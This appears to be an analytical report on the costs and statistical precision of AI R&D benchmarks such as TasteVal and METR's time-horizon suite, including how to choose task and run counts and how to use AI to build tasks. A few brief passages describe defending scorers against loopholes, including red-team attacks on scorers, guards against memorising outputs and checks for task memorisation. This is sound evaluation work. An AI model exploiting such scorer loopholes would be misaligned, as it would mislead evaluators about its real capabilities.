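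Jaffe and Sherburn get a different kind of measurement for the extra money. SUPER's solutions provide correct answers, so its scores measure how often an agent gets a small task right. TasteVal's expert attempts measure how far and how quickly skilled people progress on an open problem with the same processor budget as the models. Evaluators who only want to know whether an agent can set up and run unfamiliar code don't need to pay for that comparison.

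*ResearchGym* avoids paying for human attempts by using the results of published papers. Its builders estimate that running the whole benchmark costs a little over $300 in API fees and about $360 in processor time. One expert attempt in TasteVal costs almost 14 times as much. The builders don't give a price for preparing the tasks, which involved a lot of manual work. The published results are also of limited use as human baselines, because the papers' authors did not work under the agents' 12-hour limit. An agent may therefore fall short of a paper because it had less time, not because it is a worse researcher.

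METR's announcement, *Bounty*, offers $3,000 to $4,500 for a task that takes an engineer 10 hours, close to TasteVal's design cost of $3,570. Most of TasteVal's higher total comes from having several experts each spend more than a week on the task after it is built.

### Cost per year of use

A suite loses value when models solve nearly all of it, when its solutions leak, or when its tasks stop resembling current research. Evaluators can compare suites with different lifespans by dividing each suite's construction cost by the number of years they expect to use it, then adding the cost of a year of evaluations. The table shows the resulting annual cost for TasteVal, assuming evaluators test 10 new models a year at $13,536 each and make no repairs.

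| | One-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, per year | $247,512 | $82,504 |
| Evaluations, per year | $135,360 | $135,360 |
| Total per year | $382,872 | $217,864 |
| Total per model evaluated | $38,287 | $21,786 |

Using the suite for three years instead of one cuts the annual cost by 43%. The percentage saved is smaller for a group that evaluates more models, because using the suite longer doesn't reduce the cost of runs.

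METR's experience suggests that one year is the safer assumption for a time-horizon suite. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and moved to an enlarged suite about ten months later, in January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December 2025 to February 2026 already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated" and called for even longer tasks. Spreading the $150,000 for baselines over ten months gives $180,000 per year, excluding design costs. METR did not lose that investment entirely, because it kept most of the old tasks in the new suite. They still help measure weaker models but reveal little about the strongest ones.

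Making the tasks longer extends the life of such a suite, but at a steep price. If time horizons double every d months, a suite that has to last m months longer needs tasks that are

2^(m/d)

times as long. Rein gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period METR had studied, and METR's figure for 2024 models was 143 days. At those rates, one extra year requires tasks 3.3 to 5.9 times as long, and three extra years require tasks 35 to 202 times as long. An eight-hour task would have to become a task of about 280 to 1,600 hours. Few evaluators could pay several experts to attempt even one of these, so a three-year life is unrealistic for a time-horizon suite with measured times unless progress slows down.

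A suite with open-ended scores may stay useful for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 already beats TasteVal's expert baseline, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but better scores are still possible. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three reference points (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date, then convert the result into human units. When models far surpass the newest reference, they can add a stronger model as another one. At current prices, the runs for that would cost about $13,500, compared with $219,000 for the original expert attempts.

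This makes three years more plausible for TasteVal, though far from certain. Each conversion between references adds uncertainty, and the ratio between two references varies by up to a factor of nine across tasks.

### Costs that budgets usually omit

The reconstruction includes only costs for which Jaffe and Sherburn give an average. The next table adds some of the missing costs, at $119 an hour. The quantities are guesses, except for the lengths of the attempt and the reading, and were chosen to show how quickly the missing costs add up.

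| Item | Assumption | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human quality checks | One 67-hour attempt per task | $63,784 |
| Infrastructure | 500 hours | $59,500 |
| Paid reading | 16 hours per expert, on top of the $9,123 | $45,696 |
| Recruiting and management | 10 hours per expert | $28,560 |
| Rejected tasks | Eight, each abandoned halfway through design | $14,280 |

These items add about $212,000, bringing the total to $459,000, or $57,000 per task. The largest addition pays the person who solves each task before the experts begin. It is included because a full attempt of the usual length would not fit into the 30 hours for design and implementation. That person may have worked much faster than the experts, or their hours may belong in a separate entry.

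Infrastructure and operations also take other people's time. Jaffe and Sherburn credit one colleague with helping build the infrastructure for the main experiment and another with operational support. A builder who reuses existing software may need far fewer than 500 hours, while a group with no existing software could need more.

Recruiting costs are easy to miss because evaluators can pass them on to contributors. METR required the contributor who wrote the *Notes* to find and manage a tester, and paid nothing for that work beyond the bounty. METR also offered $20 for referring a successful task builder, paid as a 10% chance of $200. Managing contractors is harder to pass on. One researcher told Barber and Denain that contractors need motivation as well as money, and that somebody has to check that they aren't just having language models do the work.

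Repairing a finished task can cost more than creating it. Li and colleagues found three faults in their benchmark's software and settings that prevented some tasks from producing any score. They also tightened the separation between agents and graders, and replaced the affected results with clean runs. In TasteVal, repeating all six runs of 20 models on one repaired task would cost $33,840 at the price for Claude Opus 5.5. Building the task and paying experts to attempt it cost $30,939. If the repair changed the problem itself, three new expert attempts would add $27,369.

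When a repair changes only the scoring code, evaluators can rescore old submissions without new runs if they kept those submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn delete each submission after scoring it but keep the code and settings needed to recreate it. To rescore, they would have to pay for the training again, but not for the model to design the experiments again. Storing at least the final submission from each run would avoid most of that expense.

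## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

Each task costs about $31,000, so an evaluator's budget limits how precisely a suite can measure a model. Extra runs cost far less than extra tasks, but they remove only part of the error.

### Why more runs help only up to a point

Evaluators usually want to know how good a model is at a kind of work, not just at the particular tasks they built. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The score would change with a different sample, or with another run on the same questions.

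Suppose a suite has T tasks and the model makes R runs on each. Let σ_b be the between-task standard deviation, which is the typical amount by which the model's true average on a task differs from its average on all tasks. Let σ_w be the within-task standard deviation, which is the typical variation from one run to the next on the same task. Averaging R independent runs divides their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by R, so a task's average has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/R. Averaging T independent tasks divides that by T:

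variance of the mean score = σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(T × R)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical error in the mean score. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the term that contains R. Halving the standard error by adding tasks takes four times as many tasks because of the square root.

Repeating each task helps less when a model tends to get the same result every time. Miller gives an example in which the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. METR describes more consistent results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table shows how much of the variance from a single run per task disappears with more runs. The METR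 column is calculated from METR's description, assuming a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks.

| Runs per task | Miller's example | METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 56% | 28% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% |

Doubling the number of tasks would remove 50% in either case. For GPT-5, no number of extra runs could do as much.

A common mistake is to count six runs on each of eight tasks as 48 independent observations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the effect of this mistake with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs per problem. Confidence intervals calculated this way were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting scores on new problems. They were also about twice as wide as necessary for describing scores on the same 99 problems, where the choice of problems adds no uncertainty.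 Results from a suite of original tasks are usually meant to predict performance beyond those tasks, so they need the wider interval.

### The cheapest number of runs

Let c_t be the cost of building one task and c_r the cost of running every model on it once. A suite then costs T × (c_t + R × c_r), and a budget of C buys C/(c_t + R × c_r) tasks. Putting that number into the variance formula gives

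variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) × (c_t + R × c_r) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on R. The term R × σ_b² × c_r rises with more runs, because money spent on runs can't buy tasks. The term σ_w² × c_t/R falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

R = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(c_t/c_r)

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives the same formula, taken from the theory of two-stage sampling. The formula does not include the total budget C, so an evaluator who receives more money should spend it on more tasks and keep the number of runs per task the same.

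At $31,000 per task and $282 per run, the square root is about 10.5 if the evaluator tests only one model. With 20 models, each extra run per task costs 20 × $282 = $5,640, and the root falls to about 2.3. The best number of runs per task is this root multiplied by σ_w/σ_b. Jaffe and Sherburn do not publish that ratio, but they report that a model's results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of their uncertainty. If σ_w is half of σ_b, the best number of runs is about five for one model and about one for 20.

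The next table uses the same assumption and shows how much more an evaluator would spend to reach the same precision if they didn't use the best number of runs.

| Runs per task | Extra cost with one model | Extra cost with 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 14% |
| 6 | Under 1% | 48% |
| 12 | 3% | 121% |

Two runs per task is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how many models the suite will test. TasteVal's six runs per task would be nearly ideal for a suite used once but look expensive for one that tests 20 models, although the older models probably cost less than $282 per run.

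Repeating runs also lets evaluators tell how much of the variation comes from the tasks and how much from the model's inconsistency, which they can't do with a single run per task. The formula leaves out this reason, but *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* concludes that it was the main one for repeating runs on its benchmark. Evaluators only need to repeat some of the tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a design with one run on each of 880 tasks and a second run on 220 of them, chosen at random before anyone sees the results. The same design would need 35 runs per model for a suite of 28 tasks, compared with 168 at six runs per task.

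Running an existing suite again adds no construction cost, so an evaluator who cannot afford another $31,000 task can still buy a few more runs. They should do so if the model's results vary enough between runs for the extra runs to matter.

### How precise TasteVal is

Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.30 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so the model might be only slightly more efficient than the best experts or more than four times as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval with a bootstrap of 1,000 samples. For each sample, they drew tasks at random, allowing repeats, then drew runs within each task and recalculated the multiplier.

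The multiplier is a ratio, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives

standard error = (ln 4.37 − ln 1.15)/(2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.34

With seven accepted tasks, the spread per task is about 0.34 × √7 ≈ 0.90. Since e^0.90 is about 2.5, the multiplier on a typical task differs from the average by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

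Halving the interval on this scale would take four times as many tasks, or 28. If the estimate stayed the same, the interval would then run from about 1.65 to 3.2. The 21 additional tasks would cost about $650,000, and six runs of one model on them would add about $35,500.

Extra runs on the existing seven tasks would barely improve the precision of the results. Even if a model's results varied as much from run to run as from task to task, replacing six runs per task with an unlimited number would reduce the standard error by only 7%.

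The choice of measure also affects how many tasks an evaluator needs. Jaffe and Sherburn report a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores how quickly the solver reached them. For Claude Opus 5.5 it is 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31. Its standard error is about 0.07 in logs, a fifth of the compute multiplier's. But final scores also differ much less between models, so the compute multiplier is better at telling Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 apart, despite its wider interval. Claude Opus 4.8 has a performance multiplier of 1.01 and a compute multiplier of 0.84. If the errors of the two models were independent, the gap between them would be about 2.1 standard errors on the compute multiplier and only 0.8 on the performance multiplier (calculated from the published intervals).

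### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Some of the uncertainty cancels when two models attempt the same tasks. If a task is easy for AI systems, both models score higher, and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison therefore calculates the difference on each task and then averages the differences.

If both models have a per-task spread of σ, and their results across tasks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference is

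2σ² × (1 − ρ)/T

At a correlation of 0, one model's results do not help predict the other's, and pairing does not reduce the variance. At 0.8, pairing cuts the variance by 80%, as much as having five times as many tasks would.

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks an evaluator needs. For a ratio of d between two models' multipliers, it becomes

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² × (1 − ρ)/(ln d)²

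The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% statistical power. The table uses TasteVal's spread of 0.90 and shows results before rounding up to whole tasks.

| True ratio between the models | Unpaired | Paired, ρ = 0.35 | Paired, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 77.3 | 50.3 | 15.5 |
| 1.25 | 255 | 166 | 51.1 |

Detecting a twofold difference takes about 27 tasks without pairing, or about 6 with pairing at a correlation of 0.8. TasteVal is therefore large enough, or nearly so, to detect differences of this size. Detecting a 1.25-fold difference takes about 51 paired tasks, which would cost about $1.6 million. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers have recently doubled every 3.0 months, and at that rate a 1.25-fold difference is about one month of progress.

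The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but TasteVal's published intervals allow a rough check. Jaffe and Sherburn give intervals for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without a separate AI coder, and another for the ratio between the two. Together these imply a correlation of about 0.8. The same calculation for the four tasks with hidden scoring gives only 0.3 to 0.4. Both checks compare a model with itself under different conditions, so neither directly measures the correlation between different models. For METR's much larger suite, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an average correlation between models of about 0.73. Some of that correlation arises because the suite mixes tasks that take seconds with tasks that take hours, and every model does better on the short ones.

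If the true correlation between two models' scores is 0.35, detecting a twofold difference takes 18 tasks instead of 6, which adds about $370,000 to the cost of the suite. An evaluator can measure the correlation by running two existing models on the first few tasks before deciding how many more to build.

Pairing also makes extra runs more valuable. It removes the effect of task difficulty that two models share, but not the random variation in each model's runs, which therefore makes up more of the remaining error. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. If the models' true averages on each task have a correlation of 0.8, the best number of runs rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.8), or about 2.2. For 20 models, that would raise the best number from about one run per task to between two and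 three.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the decision the evaluator has to make. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used existing results from public benchmarks to check how many tasks would have led to the same conclusions as the full set. With a threshold of 0 percentage points, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved. With a threshold of 10 points, 35% was enough. This method assumes the full benchmark's conclusions are correct, so it cannot show whether the full benchmark has enough tasks.

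Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions about question scores, an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80% power. Building that many original AI R&D tasks would cost about $30 million at TasteVal's price per task.

### When the sample is too small for the usual formulas

The calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large sample approximately follows a bell curve, but seven tasks is not a large sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of pass-or-fail results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from success rates they had chosen. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Standard intervals and bootstrap intervals were both too narrow. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the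 true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so even less often with fewer questions.

The standard formula doesn't work when a model passes or fails every task. If a model passes all eight tasks in a suite, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in ordinary statistical software. For eight passes out of eight, the Wilson interval runs from about 68% to 100% (calculated).

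TasteVal's scores are continuous, so these simulations don't apply to it directly, but it has a similar problem. Evaluators have to estimate the spread from the same few tasks and may underestimate it. The standard correction for seven tasks is to replace 1.96 with 2.45, a value from Student's t-distribution. Claude Opus 5.5's interval then widens from 1.15–4.37 to roughly 1.0–5.3. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the model as significantly better than the expert baseline, but with this correction the result is borderline. The correction is approximate because it assumes that the logarithms of the per-task multipliers follow a bell curve, which can't be verified with seven values.

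The same correction applies to the power calculation. With six paired tasks, the corrected chance of detecting a twofold difference is about two in three instead of four in five. Reaching four in five takes eight tasks.

Confidence intervals in AI evaluation often seem to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation methods report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the correct size, a planner who relies on it will build a quarter of the tasks needed.

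### What METR gained from more long tasks

METR enlarged its suite, raising the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which provides a test of these formulas with real tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. The table uses the intervals METR published for the old and new suites. The last two columns show the upper end of each interval divided by the lower end, so a smaller number means a more precise estimate.

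| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Old upper ÷ lower | New upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0 | 4.7 |

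On a log scale, Claude Opus 4.5's interval shrank by about 40%. By the square-root rule, increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 would shrink it by 33%, while increasing the whole suite from 170 tasks to 228 would shrink it by only 14%. The long tasks therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. The intervals for weaker models shrank much less, and the interval for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 became wider. Building tasks far above or below a model's ability does little to make its score more precise.

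Only a small part of a large suite may be near the level of the best models. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. If a model passes half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 13 percentage points. METR's method also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, so the time horizon doesn't depend on those 14 alone, but each of them has a large influence on it.

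A few machine learning tasks greatly raised the time horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) estimated it at 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 public ones. Almost all of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks in the enlarged suite. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from between 25 and 50% to at least 86%. METR found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of optimization problem, and considers the case an example of how much a small number of tasks can change a result.

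The note calls the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The published intervals include this uncertainty but not errors in the task lengths, and METR estimated most of the lengths for the long tasks. The intervals also treat the suite as a random sample from a specific kind of work, although METR acknowledges that it added tasks without rigid selection criteria.

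Measuring high reliability would require a far larger suite. METR estimates that a 99% time horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even a perfect score on 300 tasks would barely rule out a failure rate of 1%, because a model with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row (0.99^300). The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, or the best models would seem less reliable than they are.

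### Whether rubric items can replace tasks

The 8,316 rubric items in PaperBench don't make up for its small number of papers (20), because the items aren't independent tests. Items from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. For example, Starace and colleagues give a submission zero on every execution and result item if it lacks the script that runs the experiments. If every submission lacked that script, more than half of the items in PaperBench would fail (4,642 of 8,316).

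Statisticians call such groups clusters. If a suite has T clusters of m items each, and two items from the same cluster have a correlation of r, the suite is worth about

T × m/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent items. With PaperBench's average of 416 items per paper, the whole set is worth about 196 even if r is only 0.1. Doubling the length of every rubric would raise that to 198, while doubling the number of papers would raise it to 391. With more and more items, the number approaches T/r, which is 200 here, and never exceeds it. The real number is probably lower still, because the rubrics differ greatly in length.

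Ignoring clusters can make results look much more precise than they are. The best model in the main PaperBench test scored 21.0%. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points if all items are treated as independent and equally weighted, but 2.9 points for 196 independent items. Miller found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. Allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%, so evaluators have to measure the effect for each benchmark.

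Rubrics still improve precision by giving partial credit. If each submission could only pass or fail, and 21% passed, the standard error with 20 papers would be about 9 points. Under the same assumption about r, the rubrics reduce that by about two thirds. Replacing a single pass-or-fail result with a detailed score therefore improves precision a lot, but making an already detailed rubric longer improves it little.

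Groups of similar tasks cause the same problem. METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 related tasks each. METR gives each task in a large family less weight and resamples whole families when it calculates intervals. SUPER derives its smaller problems from 45 solutions, so those problems form clusters too.

### Whether trends are firmer than single scores

Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in TasteVal's trend than in any single model's score, and METR says the same of its time horizons. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI systems, every model's score rises by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, this raises the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

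TasteVal's recent trend is still uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Over a year, that interval corresponds to growth of about 5-fold to 130-fold. They used the data to choose the date when the trend changed, and the change fell at the same model release in only 48% of their bootstrap samples. When they repeated the analysis with many other settings, the typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Those checks mostly reuse the same eight tasks, so they are weak evidence of what a new set of tasks would show.

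Changing the tasks can also change the slope, as happened when METR enlarged its suite. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Errors cancel in a trend only if they affect old and new models equally, and new tasks may favor the skills that developers have improved most recently.

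A trend is more reliable when it covers a longer period, because an error in one model's result is then smaller relative to the total growth. METR's original data cover almost 12 doublings, from a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon is one doubling out of 12. TasteVal's recent trend covers only about three doublings, from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the same error matters four times as much.

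*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeats METR's analysis using only 32 fully private tasks out of 170. A METR author replied that the smaller number of tasks widens the error by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. The early models failed all 32 tasks, so the data covered only about a third of the original period, which widens the error in the slope by another factor of three. Together the two effects make the error almost seven times as large. Another METR author described an early graph based only on HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending that trend by just 12 months gave time horizons anywhere from 30 minutes to two years.

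METR solved this problem by writing 66 very short tasks that the early models could sometimes do. These tasks were far cheaper to build and time than eight-hour research tasks, and they made the trend much more precise, although they did not make the newest models' scores more precise. Testing older models is another inexpensive way to lengthen a trend, but it depends on those models still being available. When METR changed its suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

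## Using AI to build tasks

Evaluators need more tasks to get more precise results, and AI systems can now do some of the work at every stage of building them. Many of the published methods produce tasks for training models, where a few faulty tasks among thousands do little harm, whereas one faulty task in an evaluation suite of eight accounts for an eighth of the result. Most of the methods also start from public datasets, papers or software, so their tasks are not original.

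### Ideas, environments and scorers

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used GPT-5 to build machine learning research tasks without human help. GPT-5 first listed 1,000 topics in batches, and each prompt included the earlier topics to avoid repeats. For each topic, it described a task and named a dataset, and software looked for the closest match on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. GPT-5 then read sample rows and wrote the starter code and the evaluation script.

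The search found no suitable dataset for 86 topics. To check the other 914 tasks, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt each one. If the attempt ended in an error or without a finite score, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error log or rewrote it from scratch. Mixing the two worked best, because always repairing kept flawed designs and always rewriting threw away useful work. Of the 914 tasks, 555 (61%) passed.

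Passing this check shows that a task runs and returns a number, but not that the number measures the right thing or that the starter code can be beaten. GPT-5 never improved on the starter code in 195 tasks, despite up to 256 attempts at each, and in 72 of those it never produced a valid solution. Some of these tasks may be hard and others impossible, but nobody can tell which are which without reference solutions.

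AI can also create the data. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one agent reduces an existing task to its abstract structure, such as the type of data and the number of labels, and invents a hidden rule that links the features to the labels. Other agents generate a small dataset from the rule, add some noise, train simple models to confirm that the rule can be learned, and write the scorer. This comes close to an original task, because no solver can have seen the labels. Anyone who knows the rule and the noise can also estimate the best possible score. But the solver only has to find a pattern that software generated, whereas much of the difficulty of TasteVal's unused multilingual task comes from messy real text.

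Other pipelines repackage public material. *MLExpert* (2026) starts from 11,649 entries in a catalog of machine learning competitions on Kaggle. An agent selects finished competitions with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 gigabytes of data. If the real test labels are secret, software sets aside part of the labeled data as a new test set, and another agent looks for flaws such as examples that appear in both the training and the test data. People then reviewed all 160 resulting tasks and dropped six, nearly 4%, because they still had problems with labels or scoring after the automated checks. *DARE-bench* (2026) uses a similar process to turn Kaggle's tabular datasets into tasks.

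*Gym-Anything* (2026) builds tasks for agents that operate ordinary software. Claude Code reads the records of earlier runs, looks for patterns in the failures and designs new tasks around them. It works through seven stages of at most two hours each, and people oversee only the final audit.

### Rubrics and reference solutions

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated much of the rubric writing for *EXP-Bench*. They made 461 tasks with 12,737 separately graded items from 51 published AI papers. That works out to about 250 items per paper, compared with 416 in PaperBench, where people wrote the rubrics.

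A language model first extracts a research question, a method and an expected result from a paper. An agent then searches the paper's code for the scripts that produce that result, and software runs them in a clean environment and compares the output with the paper. If the run fails, the agent tries again. Once the scripts work, the agent turns them into a list of steps, which becomes the standard for grading a solver's code. Finally, a person compares the finished task with the paper. Kon and colleagues describe this review as light because the correct code and results already exist.

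Much of this saving would disappear for an original task, because the reviewer has no paper to compare it with. The open-ended replication tasks described in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) have a similar dependence on sources, because their grading criteria come from the methods they replicate and the evidence a replication needs. AI could still draft a rubric for an original task, but an expert would have to decide what a good answer contains.

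The most informative experiment on reference solutions is in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with the builders of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. The method starts with a command-line task that already has a working solution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, adds steps to the solution and then rewrites the tests and instructions to match. The new solution has to pass the new tests on a fresh machine, and accepted tasks become the starting points for the next round. Fifteen rounds turned 639 tasks into 37,484 at about $0.05 each, which works out to less than $2,000 in total.

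In a smaller experiment, 65.9% of candidate tasks passed validation when the model began with the solution, compared with 41.8% when it began with the instructions. Reusing accepted tasks as starting points raised these rates to 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Human builders could also write the solution first, since doing so exposes gaps in the instructions.

The experiment also shows that a model can build tasks it cannot solve. Given four attempts per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of a sample from the first round but only 2.5% of a sample from the last. The typical solution grew from 67 lines to 374. These tasks became harder by adding steps, whereas open-ended research is hard because it requires finding a better method than the known ones. A builder cannot produce such a method by extending an old solution.

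A working solution doesn't guarantee good tests either. In 32.8% of the first-round tasks that Li, Shi and colleagues sampled, the tests reflected few of the requirements in the instructions, although all of these tasks had passed validation. By the last round the share had fallen to 1.2%, but the tests in a typical task still covered only 57% of the stated requirements.

### AI attackers and AI coders in TasteVal

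Jaffe and Sherburn used AI for narrower jobs. Before a person attempts a task, both AI systems and people try to break it. AI is well suited to this work because a person can inspect the submission from a successful attack, and a failed attack uses only computing time. A failed attack is weak evidence that the scorer is safe, though, since a stronger model may find a loophole later. In describing their quality checks, Jaffe and Sherburn don't say how many flaws the AI attackers found.

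Their AI coder, which implements the human experts' experiments, probably saves far more labor. The best expert attempts averaged about 43 accepted proposals. If a person needed an hour to implement each one, the coder saved about 43 hours per attempt, or about $5,100 at $119 an hour. That is more than the estimated $3,570 for designing and implementing a whole task, and the saving recurs with every attempt.

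A suite that also measures coding skill could not save this labor, because a baseline produced with an AI coder would not measure that skill.

### A test suite with automated construction

An automated pipeline built part of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 (October 2026). The benchmark keeps 46 older, individually designed tasks and adds 31 new ones. Li and colleagues made 30 of the new tasks with a method they call reconstruction.

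The builders start with a working program, such as one that aligns laser scans of a landscape. They choose which of its parameters to vary and run it under many settings to produce scenarios with known outputs. The solver receives six of these scenarios as examples, and three stay hidden for grading. The solver never sees the original program and has to write one that behaves the same way. A safeguard prevents the solver from earning credit by memorizing the six published outputs.

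Each task also has a six-stage scale for partial credit. The 15 models averaged 0.22 on the 30 tasks when only complete solutions counted and 0.65 with partial credit.

A task has to pass three checks before it enters the benchmark. The original program must run reproducibly and get full marks on every hidden scenario. The starter files must leave real work to do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compares the instructions with the scoring code to confirm that the instructions contain enough information without revealing hidden answers.

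This method is cheap in principle because the working program serves as the reference solution and the scorer only has to compare outputs. However, Li and colleagues don't report the construction cost or the share of candidates they rejected. They also don't describe what people did, so it is unclear who chose the programs and parameters or judged whether the starter files left enough work. The earlier experiment's cost of $0.05 per task can't be used as an estimate here, because that method extends existing tasks instead of turning programs into new ones.

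The generated tasks were easier for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved 24 of the 30 but only 13 of the other 47. Astra ranked first overall only because of the generated tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead on the rest. A suite's ranking of models can therefore depend on how many tasks of each type an automated method supplies.

None of the 30 tasks is in the benchmark's category for research reproduction and machine learning. A builder could try the method on an AI R&D task by hiding a training script and asking the solver to recreate it from loss curves. But the best possible answer would be an exact copy of the script, so the task could not measure whether a solver improves on what people already know.

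### How much AI can save

If a step accounts for a share s of the budget and AI cuts its cost by a fraction f, the total cost falls by a fraction s × f. Design and implementation account for about 12% of TasteVal's reconstructed construction cost of $247,512, so using AI for them could save at most that share. Cutting their cost by 80% would save $22,848, or 9% of the total.

AI help with design benefits a suite more when the suite spends less on human attempts. The table assumes an 80% saving on design throughout. Its last column gives the calculated number of tasks that the original budget for eight would then buy.

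| Human work per task | Cost of eight tasks without AI help | Saving | Tasks for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three expert attempts | $247,512 | 9% | 8.8 |
| Two expert attempts | $174,528 | 13% | 9.2 |
| One expert attempt | $101,544 | 23% | 10.3 |
| Estimated length only | $36,176 | 63% | 21.7 |

With three expert attempts per task, the savings are too small to fund even one more task, and the standard error falls by only 5%. When task lengths are estimated instead, the suite grows to almost 22 tasks, and the standard error falls by 39% if the new tasks are as varied as the old ones. METR's suite lies between these cases. If design made up 71% of its combined cost, as roughly estimated earlier, the same help would cut that cost by 57%.

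Building a suite more cheaply doesn't make it cheaper to run. Six runs of one model on 22 tasks would cost about $37,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's price, more than the $36,176 it cost to build the tasks.

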